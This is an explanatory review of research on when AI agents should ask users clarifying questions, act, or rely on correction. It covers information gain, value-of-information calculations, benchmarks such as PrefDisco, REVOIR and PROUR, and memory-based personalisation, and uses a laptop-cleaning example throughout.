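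Information gain agrees fairly well with human judgement. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a graduate-level annotator saw the remaining candidates, the conversation so far and two possible next questions. The annotator chose the question with the higher calculated gain in 153 of 200 cases (76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing). The test used only one annotator and left out pairs with nearly equal gains.

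### OPEN

A prompted language model doesn't calculate any of this. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs one with a statistical model in a system called OPEN. The language model identifies the features that matter and words the questions, while the statistical model estimates the user's preferences and selects what to ask.

For news articles, GPT-4 lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The statistical model represents a reader's preferences as one weight per feature. Each weight starts with a normal distribution centered on zero, with a wider distribution for features that GPT-4 ranked higher. Each question asks the reader to choose between two options, each with two features, so there are 990 possible pairs of options. OPEN picks the pair with the highest information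 gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with two sample articles.

An option's score for a given reader is the sum of the weights of its features. OPEN uses the same formula as a reward model to turn the gap between two scores into the probability that the reader chooses one option over the other. After each answer, OPEN updates its belief with Bayes' rule and uses the resulting probabilities as its user model.

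The exact calculation is intractable, so OPEN keeps a sample of possible sets of weights, which the researchers call personas. Suppose A is about science and politics, and B is about celebrities and food. For one persona, A's weights add up to 1 and B's to 0, so it would choose A with probability 0.73. For another, the totals are reversed, so it would choose A with probability 0.27. If the reader picks A, the first persona's probability relative to the second's rises by a factor of 2.7. OPEN then fits new normal distributions to the reweighted personas and draws a fresh sample.

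Handa and colleagues tested six combinations of question and prediction methods, with about 40 people each. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. The full OPEN system improved its predictions most over the session. It did worse when GPT-4 chose the comparisons without calculating information gain, or when GPT-4 made the predictions from OPEN's questions. Participants who had to interpret the feature codes themselves specified their preferences significantly less well, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

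These results support keeping explicit beliefs more than asking for comparisons. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than OPEN's comparisons. OPEN's statistical model can't use free-text answers, so the experiment couldn't test combining open questions with explicit beliefs, which might work better still. Participants' own rankings of the ten features by importance predicted their choices poorly, which suggests that asking people directly about their priorities may not reveal how they choose. The study covered only news articles.

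### How well models find hidden preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models find out what a user wants by asking questions. It uses three tasks: the game of 20 Questions, personal advice and text summaries. In each, one model plays a user with a hidden object or hidden preferences, and the model being tested asks one question per turn. After each answer, the tested model also gives a guess, a recommendation or a summary, and a third model judges whether that response fits everything the user wants. The conversation ends when the judge approves, or after 20 turns in the game and 10 in the other tasks.

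The researchers summarise the success rates as 32% to 98%, though individual results range from 7% to 100%. The subject made a large difference. When users had three hidden preferences, the four assistants satisfied all three in 87% to 93% of medical conversations but only 17% to 50% of shopping conversations. In 20 Questions, GPT-4o-mini identified 93% of fruits when it knew the object was a fruit and 20% when it didn't.

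One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai but hadn't said that they avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then about fine or casual dining, and then about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, Indian regions, dishes from Maharashtra and festivals, and didn't ask about diet until its fifth question. The most frequent mistakes in the advice task, though, were to discover a preference and then neglect it later in the conversation, or to follow it only partly in the recommendation.

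These scores warrant some caution. An assistant counts as successful if any one of its drafts passes, which is a lenient standard. The judge, GPT-4o, followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations, according to a panel of other models. All four assistants were small or inexpensive models.

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *InfoQuest*, tested larger models on vaguer requests. They wrote 500 opening messages that could each have come from two different people, which gave 1,000 scenarios with different goals and constraints. A five-item checklist recorded whether the assistant had uncovered the important facts within ten turns. Because the simulated user revealed at most one fact per message, the ideal conversation took about five turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 4.39 items in an average of 8 turns. Its reasoning version scored 4.38, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also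 a reasoning model, only 3.63. The models often gave long, generic advice where a question would have helped. Even these scores may be flattering, because the simulated user started to drop hints after two unproductive turns.

### When asking makes the answer worse

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested whether asking users questions does any harm beyond the time it takes. They tested 21 models on ten existing benchmarks, including mathematics, science and social reasoning. Each problem has a correct answer, but users differ in how they want it explained. For example, one patient wants reassurance in plain words and another wants the medical terms. *PrefDisco* contains 10,000 pairings of a problem with a simulated user, who answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing.

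Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the full list of preferences. Another model graded how well each explanation suited the user. The scores were rescaled so that 0 means no better than the generic explanation and 100 means as good as the one written with the full list.

The average score after the models asked questions was below zero in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%). OpenAI's o3 scored −50.4 on a logic test, and the highest score was 40.3, by Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics. Although the system prompt included an instruction to find out the user's preferences, the models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. The researchers suggest that the models often changed parts of the explanation that already suited the user.

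Models that asked more questions tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.445, but this doesn't show that asking more would improve a model's score. When models were forced to ask two, four or eight questions, their explanations suited users better on social reasoning but worse on mathematics and science. Personalisation also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% to 61.8% when models were given the full list of preferences and to 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from having to ask about them.

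Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, tested a system called CAPE on four of the ten benchmarks. Like OPEN, CAPE uses a statistical model to estimate the user's preferences and choose each question. It first learns from other users which preferences go together. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, for example, CAPE infers that she probably wants formal definitions and asks about those next. The table shows results after five questions, on a similar scale from 0 for a generic reply to 100 for one written with knowledge of all the user's preferences.

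| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

In the third row, a system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences came within six points of CAPE on every benchmark, which makes the large gap between prompting and CAPE less impressive. Both systems had learned from complete preference profiles of other users, which the prompted model never saw. Choosing the questions carefully also added little. After five questions, CAPE had closed 24% of the remaining gap, and a version that asked at random had closed 21%. Most of the benefit came from knowing how preferences go together, so a developer without such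 profiles shouldn't expect the same results. Like PrefDisco, the experiment used only simulated users, and neither study covers the frontier models of 2026.

### What goes wrong in questions

Asking too little seems to be more common in these tests than asking too much, and training doesn't entirely fix it. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers removed details from requests and trained a model to ask for them. With a patient simulated user and a fixed number of questions, training raised the model's score for recovering what the user wanted by 50.6 points. When the trained model could decide when to stop, it asked too few questions and missed some of the details. Asking too many questions also causes problems, especially when they repeat. A participant in the OPEN study complained that the chatbot kept asking "the same exact question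 in the same way".

Generic questions take up the user's time and tell the agent little. Bose and colleagues found that their model trained with reinforcement learning asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions about a medical problem. None of those questions concerned anything the users cared about, and in each conversation the user replied to four out of five questions that they had no strong preference. Another model, CollabLLM, adapted its follow-up questions more often but kept to broad topics such as the user's background. It reached only 20% to 26% of the full-preference score.

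A leading question can produce a false answer. Suppose the agent asks, "You don't need old-projects any more, do you?", and an owner who needs the folder still agrees 40% of the time, because she is busy or assumes the agent has checked. The information gain then falls from 0.47 to 0.23 bits. If the owner agrees, there is still about a 4% chance that she needs the folder, but an agent that fully trusts her answer will treat that chance as zero. GATE's questions didn't noticeably sway people this way. On the test cases, participants who had answered GPT-4's questions said yes about as often as those who had written prompts.

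Some questions are impossible for the user to answer. If the agent asks which system caches it can safely clear, most owners will reply that they don't know, whatever the truth is. The information gain is then zero, however uncertain the agent was. It would do better to look up the caches itself and ask whether she still edits video on this laptop. (Users who have not yet formed a preference are a harder case.)

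Even good questions can make users check an agent's responses less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a language model for six kinds of everyday decision, with or without clarifying questions. Those who got questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke an explicit requirement. They were also more likely to accept a mistake when it concerned something the model had asked about. For example, the laptop's owner might tell the agent to keep this year's videos, and the agent might ask whether to sort the rest by date or size. If its plan sorts them as she wanted but deletes one of this year's videos, she may be more likely to miss that than a similar mistake with her photos, which the agent never asked about.

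## Deciding whether to ask, act or rely on correction

A question takes up the user's time, and the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that it can also make her check the result less carefully. An agent therefore has to work out which questions are worth asking. It can't decide this from information gain alone, which doesn't measure the harm a wrong guess could do. In the laptop example, the question about the report's format had a higher information gain than the one about the old-projects folder, but only a wrong guess about the folder could destroy the owner's work.

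### The value of an answer

The value of information, a measure that decision theorists developed in the 1960s, is the expected improvement in the outcome from knowing an answer before acting. For a question q with possible answers y, it is

VOI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · max E[U | y] − max E[U]

Here U is how good the outcome is for the user, and "max" means the agent picks the best available action. The agent finds the best action for each possible answer, averages the resulting values of U, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value it could expect without asking. It should ask if the difference outweighs the inconvenience of asking.

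Suppose that deleting the old-projects folder is worth 10 points if the owner doesn't need it and −100 if she does. Leaving it alone is worth 4 points, because the agent can still clear some temporary files. Asking her subtracts 1 point, and the agent's probability that she needs the folder is 0.1.

| Choice | Not needed (90%) | Needed (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | 10 | −100 | −1 |
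| Leave it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then delete or leave | 10 | 4 | 9.4, or 8.4 after the cost |

Without asking, the agent's best choice is to leave the folder, which is worth 4. A reliable answer raises the expected value to 9.4, so the value of information is 5.4, well above the 1 point lost by asking. For the report, if the right format is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a guess scores 0.5 on average and a reliable answer raises that to 1. The gain of 0.5 is less than the point lost by asking, so the agent should pick a format without asking, even though the answer would provide about twice as many bits of information as the answer about the folder.

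With these payoffs, the agent should ask about the folder whenever the probability that the owner needs it is between about 1% and 83%. It should delete the folder if the probability is lower and leave it alone if the probability is higher.

Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, an answer can't worsen the expected outcome for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, because the agent can always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this well-known result. But real language models can do worse after asking questions. In the *PrefDisco* experiment, models' explanations suited users less well when the models had asked questions first.

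### When the user can undo a mistake

Now suppose the agent can move the folder to a recoverable bin. The owner can restore it with a couple of clicks, so a wrong deletion is worth +2 instead of −100. Acting at once is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, while asking is still worth 8.4. The agent should delete the folder without asking and let her restore it if necessary. Its belief about the folder hasn't changed, but a mistake now does less harm. Asking is now best only if the probability that she needs the folder is between 50% and 83%.

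This calculation assumes that she notices the mistake before the bin empties. If she doesn't, the deletion is worth −100. Acting is as good as asking only if she catches at least 92% of wrong deletions. An agent that relies on correction should therefore tell her plainly what it moved and how long she has to restore it.

### How REVOIR chooses

REVOIR, the system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built on the assistance game, applies this reasoning to conversations. One of its test questions asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film versions. REVOIR handles such a question as follows:

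1. A language model proposes five intents, such as "the 1947 film" and "the 1994 remake", and gives each a weight.
2. The model drafts an answer and five possible clarifying questions.
3. It grades the draft against each intent and averages the grades by weight, which gives the value of answering now.
4. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates its belief, drafts a new answer and grades that. The average, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking, V_ask.
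5. If the user can correct a wrong answer, it also simulates her corrections and adds the expected benefit to the value of answering. The result is V_act.
6. It asks the best question if V_ask is higher than V_act, and otherwise gives its answer.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the 1947 film, 0.3 for the remake and 0.1 for a television version, and that an answer scores 1 if it fits the user's version and 0 if it doesn't. Naming Edmund Gwenn, who played the part in 1947, has an expected score of 0.6. Asking "Which version?" first should raise the expected score to 1, so if the conversation ends with the answer, REVOIR asks the question.

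If the user can reply, REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, which here gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. V_act becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as V_ask. REVOIR then answers at once, and 60% of users don't need to reply.

In this test, a message carries no penalty up to a word limit, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice the limit. The penalty reflects the effort of reading and typing but not the interruption itself, which may matter more to someone who has left an agent to work alone.

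### Tests with ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several valid readings. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the test the first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. For methods with word limits, the limits are 200 words for the assistant's messages and 100 for the user's. Clarifications are questions plus corrections.

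| Method | Clarifications, answer final | Score | Clarifications, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until certain enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Maximise information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

The scores are close together, and even a model that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619. REVOIR's main advantage is that it needed fewer clarifications when the user could correct it, while every other method that asks questions needed more. It also used more computation. With these word limits and a final answer, it used about 16,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per conversation, compared with 2,600 for the prompted model. With GPT-5.4-mini, a larger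 model, the information-gain and certainty methods came close to REVOIR's score with final answers but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

More reasoning didn't replace this calculation. When the researchers ran the prompted version of GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, its scores rose little and unevenly, and it asked very few clarifying questions above the "low" setting. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra tokens to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask. This fits Laban's finding that reasoning models did no better than other models when instructions arrived in pieces.

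A third option is to answer several readings of the question at once. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the Santas from several versions of the story in one reply, and these direct answers outscored all the methods that asked questions. The result partly reflects lenient grading, which didn't penalise length. Still, one reply that covers every likely reading can save the user a question when she only wants information, though an agent can't cover every reading this way when the request is to delete something.

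### Tests with household tasks

The second test used ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent cooks in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share of them that the agent satisfies. A model from the ADAPT paper scored 44%. It was trained for this task with ReflectionDPO, a method that fine-tunes a model to ask questions that help it imitate a teacher that knows the preferences.

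REVOIR used the same underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B, without further training. With other users' preferences as examples in its prompt, it satisfied 56.0% for new users and 58.8% for users whose profiles were among the examples, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. Without examples, it satisfied 49.5% to 51.5%, about as much as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 points, too small to explain why REVOIR asked so few. It presumably found few questions that would change its plan.

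### Limits of REVOIR

REVOIR values each question as if the agent had to act right after the answer, so it can undervalue questions that help only in combination. For example, the agent could ask whether there is another copy of old-projects. A yes might not make deletion safe, because the copy could be out of date, so REVOIR may give the question no value. But the question is useful if the agent can then ask when the owner last updated the copy. REVOIR also can't freely mix questions with actions that don't end the task, and in the cooking test the agent asked all its questions before it started.

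Both experiments used simulated users. As a check, nine people read recorded conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Several of those 10 looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore let more mistakes pass than the simulated users in REVOIR's test, which would make relying on correction less attractive.

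### Confidence thresholds and conformal prediction

How confident an agent should be before acting without asking depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. In the laptop example, it should be about 99% sure that the folder is junk if deletion is permanent, but 50% is enough if the folder can be recovered from the bin. A fixed confidence threshold is much simpler, but it will be wrong in one case or the other. In the CondAmbigQA test, the method that asked until it was certain enough used three times as many clarifications when the user could correct it, even though mistakes then did less harm.

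KnowNo, a system that researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind built for robots in 2023, sets its threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The robot's language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. To set the threshold, the developers first collect example requests with known correct steps and record the probability the model gave each correct step. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they use the 90th highest of these probabilities as the threshold. For a new request, the robot keeps every step whose probability is at or above the threshold. If exactly one step is left, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person for help.

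If new requests resemble the examples, the list will contain the correct step at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are very inaccurate. Few methods in this field come with such a guarantee. But it holds only on average across requests, and it treats all mistakes alike. A 10% error rate would be acceptable for report formats, whereas a 10% chance of being wrong about old-projects makes permanent deletion worth −1. Developers can set a stricter target for dangerous actions or require the agent to always ask before taking them.

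### Unclear requests and hard tasks

A low confidence score also doesn't show what the agent is unsure about. An agent told to buy a shirt may be unsure because the user gave no size, or because the shop sells 400 shirts that match her description. The user can tell it the size, but the agent has to search the 400 shirts itself.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a prompt to separate doubt about the request from doubt about the action. Before each action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 for fully specified to 1 for critical details missing. It then chooses an action and rates its confidence in that action. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification.

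Matsnev tested five models on an online shop and a simulated household, with 100 tasks for each method in each setting. He removed details from half of the tasks, so that "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". He compared the method with a prompt that asked for a single confidence score, and measured results with F1, which is high only if the agent catches most incomplete requests and rarely asks about complete ones. The method raised average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 in the household and from 0.18 to 0.46 in the shop.

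These gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks, which gets an F1 of about 0.67 if half the requests are incomplete. The new method barely beats that score in the household and falls well short of it in the shop. Results also varied widely between models. In the shop, GLM-4.7 scored 0.76 and GPT-5.1 only 0.15.

The effect of the cut-off also varied by model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp improved from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07. The extra ratings may also distract the agent from the task. Average success across all his benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, and in some failed attempts the agent had reasoned at length about whether the request was complete but hardly explained its action. He concludes that developers should train this distinction into models instead of prompting for it.

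### Asking the user or checking the world

An agent can often get missing information from a better source than the user. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a later flight. Only she can say what "later" means to her, but the agent can look up her ticket number in the booking system. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PROUR, a system that chooses between acting, asking the user and checking the available records.

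PROUR first has a language model guess the user's goal five times independently. For each guess k, it estimates a probability distribution p_k over the agent's next action. It then splits the entropy H of the average distribution p̄ into two parts:

- disagreement between the guesses: H(p̄) − (1/5) Σ H(p_k)
- doubt that remains within each guess: (1/5) Σ H(p_k)

If the disagreement is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. If it is lower but the remaining doubt is above 0.20, the agent checks the records. Otherwise it acts.

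Suppose half the agent's guesses about the laptop are that the owner is about to sell it, so the agent should wipe the disk, and the other half are that she needs space for an update, so it should clear the downloads folder. Each guess leads to one definite action, so the whole bit of entropy comes from disagreement between guesses, and the agent should ask her. Now suppose every guess is that she wants to remove a duplicate folder, but the agent can't tell which copy is older. The guesses agree, so the whole bit comes from doubt within each one, and the agent should check the files' dates.

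Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write questions for both the user and the records. A question to the user received a higher reward if the reply raised the probability the model assigned to the user's true goal. A query to the records received a higher reward if the result raised the probability the model assigned to the next step in a reference solution.

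PROUR was tested on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Of 19,022 moments in such tasks when information was missing, 89.1% concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned the user. These shares could be very different for work that depends on taste. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent based on Qwen3-8B completed and the average number of steps it took.

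| Strategy | Shop (%) | Airline (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.8 | 18.0 | 28.9 |
| Ask the user only | 24.3 | 26.0 | 23.2 |
| Check the records only | 15.7 | 30.0 | 30.7 |
| Model chooses from a prompt | 23.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0 | 29.3 | 21.3 |

PROUR did best on average and needed the fewest steps. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so small differences on it mean little. When the agent is stronger, choosing the right source seems to matter more than training the question writer. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, average success rose from 37.1% to 46.9% with an untrained question writer and to 48.2% with the trained one.

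The thresholds still don't account for how harmful a mistake would be. If every guess gives deletion a probability of 97%, both measures fall below their thresholds and PROUR acts. But with a 3% chance that the owner needs old-projects, asking is worth more (8.8) than permanent deletion (6.7). A value-of-information calculation could treat a check as a question that puts no burden on the user. It could also count the benefit of finding a current backup, which would keep a wrong deletion from being a disaster.

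### Whether models ask when they are unsure

Most deployed agents don't run these calculations, so it matters whether models ask at the right moments on their own. Researchers can test this with reference games, in which one player describes an object and the other has to pick it out. Each game has a known right answer, so researchers can tell when a question would have helped.

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, gave models descriptions that people had written for one of three coloured grids. Each model first chose a grid five times without the option to ask, and the researchers measured its confidence by how much its choices agreed. They then told it to ask a question if it was uncertain.

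GPT-5-mini asked a question in 13% of rounds (6% for the easiest grids and 17% for the others). It tended to ask in hard cases, since its earlier choices had been right in 71% of the rounds where it asked, compared with 91% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in 24% of rounds, but about as often for easy grids as for hard ones. The smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL, which had been right only 53% of the time, never asked in these rounds.

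When Qwen-72B did ask questions, they were often poor. One of the researchers judged that only 42% of its 116 questions addressed what was unclear. Many were generic, such as asking the speaker to clarify which grid she meant. She answered them all helpfully, but the model's accuracy in those rounds fell from 77.6% to 74.1%. The drop amounts to only four rounds and may be chance, but asking had no clear benefit.

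*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), describes a harder game with newer models. A person who cannot see the puzzle pieces tells the AI which of 24 similar ones to place. When the researchers gave recorded instructions and images of the pieces to three models, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 in 16.7% and GPT-5.5 in 6.2%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often in turns where the original AI player had chosen wrongly (22.3%) as in those where it had chosen correctly (11.1%). GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show a pattern.

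The researchers also had the models state how likely each piece was to be the right one. Vaguer instructions made the models less accurate and, appropriately, less certain. But when the board contained look-alike pieces, the models made many more mistakes and reported hardly any extra doubt. They often moved their confidence to the wrong look-alike instead of dividing it among the candidates. As a result, their stated uncertainty was a weak guide to errors. In comparisons of a wrong placement with a correct one, the models reported more uncertainty about the wrong one only 55% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Any rule that uses stated uncertainty to decide when to ask a question will miss many mistakes.

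### Whether people catch the mistakes

If agents seldom ask, users have to catch their errors. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read recorded puzzle conversations and decided whether to accept the AI's latest move. Each person saw one type of message.

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves (%) | Accepted wrong moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0 | 78.3 |
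| Plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Plus doubts, added only to wrong moves | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| Plus doubts, added when the model was uncertain | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| The original message and the board | 64.8 | 30.1 |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. They would have caught about 22% of the mistakes, far below the 92% needed for the laptop's recoverable bin. A precise description of the action helped them catch more mistakes without rejecting more correct moves. On the laptop, the agent should therefore write "I moved old-projects, 38 GB, last opened in May, to the bin" instead of just "Done".

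Expressions of doubt helped most when the researchers used the right answers to decide which moves were wrong and added doubt to those, which no real agent could do. When the expressions were based on the model's own uncertainty, they led people to reject many more correct moves and were less useful overall than the description alone. The participants judged recordings and had no stake in the puzzle. The laptop's owner might look more closely at her own files, but she might also be busy with something else.

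### When to stop asking

An agent that asks questions must also decide when to stop asking and answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 simulated conversations that begin with an unclear request. After a clarifying question, the user might give a precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory or false reply, or refuse to clarify. The model should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again in the other cases. The table shows how often four of the models chose correctly.

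| Model | Precise reply (%) | Vague reply (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 95.5 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 36.5 | 72.9 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon, especially in later turns. This is true of Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 87.4% on the first turn to 20.9% on the third. But Gemini's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 64.4% on the second turn, then rose to 79.7% on the third. The turns are also hard to compare because conversations with precise or refusing users end after two, so the third turn includes only users who still need another question. The table shows models asking too much as well. Gemini kept questioning 85% of the users who had refused to say more, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after most precise replies.

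The researchers built ClarifyAgent, which tracks the missing details and guesses the user's type. It raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 71.2% to 88.4%, and its accuracy with refusing users from 44.4% to 81.7%. ClarifyAgent had an advantage, though, because it sorted users into the same six types the researchers had used to write the conversations.

The benchmark's answer key also doesn't depend on how useful a further question would be. It always counts another question to a contradictory user as correct, even if her next reply is unlikely to be any clearer. An immediate answer isn't always right either when a user refuses to clarify. If the laptop's owner replies "just get on with it" when the agent asks about old-projects, the agent still knows almost nothing about whether she needs the folder. If deletion is permanent, the best choice is still to leave the folder alone and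 clear the temporary files.

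## Learning personal tastes across sessions

An agent that already knew how the owner treats old work might not have needed to ask about the old-projects folder. Suppose it had cleared the same laptop in March and noted that she keeps client files for years. In October it could start with a probability of 0.5, instead of 0.25, that she needs the folder, and the year of disuse would then lower that to 0.25 rather than 0.1. Tastes like this last beyond a single task. Single-turn training doesn't reward a model for learning them, because there is no later session in which they could be useful.

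### The memory cycle

The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a closed loop. The agent builds a profile from what the user says and does, uses it to plan and act, and then corrects the profile based on the outcome. Signals can be explicit, such as "keep reports short", or implicit, as when the user cuts a report in half. Explicit signals are clearer but rarer. The table shows how one signal moves through the loop.

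| Step | On the laptop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The owner changes a report from a table to a list | The change came from her son, who was using the laptop |
| Record | The agent writes "prefers lists" | She wanted a list only because she was reading on her phone |
| Store | It saves the note with the date and the task | A later summary of the notes drops the date and the task |
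| Retrieve | A month later she asks for a budget, and the agent looks for relevant notes | The search finds nothing, because the note is about "reports" |
| Apply | It writes the budget as a list | A table would have made the figures easier to compare |
| Revise | She turns the list back into a table, and the agent narrows the note | She puts up with the list, and the agent counts it as a success |

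These failures compound. If each of the first five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, a taste would reach the finished work only 59% of the time. Xu and colleagues point out that most methods cover only part of the loop. Most experiments also test only part of it, so a good result on one step is weak evidence about the whole loop.

### Learning from edits

People who use a writing assistant often correct its draft before they send it, which gives the agent a signal without any extra work for them. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built an early system around this. Their framework, PRELUDE, scores an agent by edit cost, which is the smallest number of tokens the user would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into her version. The agent tries to keep the total over all sessions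 low. Their algorithm, CIPHER, handles each new document as follows:

1. It compares the document with earlier ones and retrieves the preferences it recorded for the most similar.
2. A language model merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and the agent writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
3. The user edits the draft, and the agent calculates the edit cost.
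4. If the cost is above a small limit, the model writes down a preference that would explain the edits. Otherwise, the agent records the description it has just used.

The last rule is necessary because a model that had to explain an unedited draft would conclude that the user has no preferences.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER for 200 rounds of summarizing and 200 of writing emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The user's tastes depended on each document's source, which the agent wasn't told. For example, the user wanted Wikipedia pages summarized as bullet points, film reviews as questions and answers, and news articles as stories for young children. On both tasks, the user edited CIPHER's drafts less in total than those of any other method tested, and the preferences CIPHER recorded were similar to the true ones. CIPHER needed at most three extra calls to the language model per round.

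PRELUDE assumes that every edit reflects the user's tastes. The simulated user fits this assumption closely, because GPT-4 first checked the draft against the hidden preference and edited it only if it fell short. A real user also edits to correct facts. If she is late for a meeting, she may send a draft she dislikes, and CIPHER would then record the wrong description as confirmed. Edit cost is also a poor measure for agents that do more than write. Restoring one folder from the bin is a small edit, but it may matter more to the laptop's owner than 200 changed words.

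CIPHER's format for recording a user's preferences has held up better than the experiment that tested it. The record is ordinary text that the user can read and correct, and the language model stays unchanged. Gao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a separate model for each user would be expensive and could invalidate the original model's safety testing.

### Following a stated preference

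If a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, a generic answer will probably include jazz clubs. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built the PREFEVAL benchmark from 1,000 such preference-question pairs. They wrote each preference in three forms, making 3,000 pairs in total. The user states the preference, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options, or mentions it in passing in a conversation about something else. The researchers put up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated real chats between the preference and the question.

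The table gives the percentage of restaurant recommendations for travellers that respected a stated preference. In the "reminder" columns, the prompt included a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | 10 turns later | With reminder | 300 turns later | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 98 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
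| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 98 | 11 | 70 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |
| o3 | 71 | 100 | 5 | 43 |

After ten turns, most of these models could find the preference but used it only when the prompt included a reminder to do so. After 300 turns, a reminder was no longer enough for most of them, so retrieval had become a problem too. Across the wider set of topics, most models did best when given the five past exchanges most similar to the question.

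Unstated preferences were harder for models to follow. When the question came almost immediately after the preference, with no reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet followed 80% of stated preferences, 41% of those revealed by choices and 19% of those mentioned in passing. A reminder raised all three rates to at least 90%. But reminders also led some models to invent preferences, or to refuse to answer because they couldn't find one.

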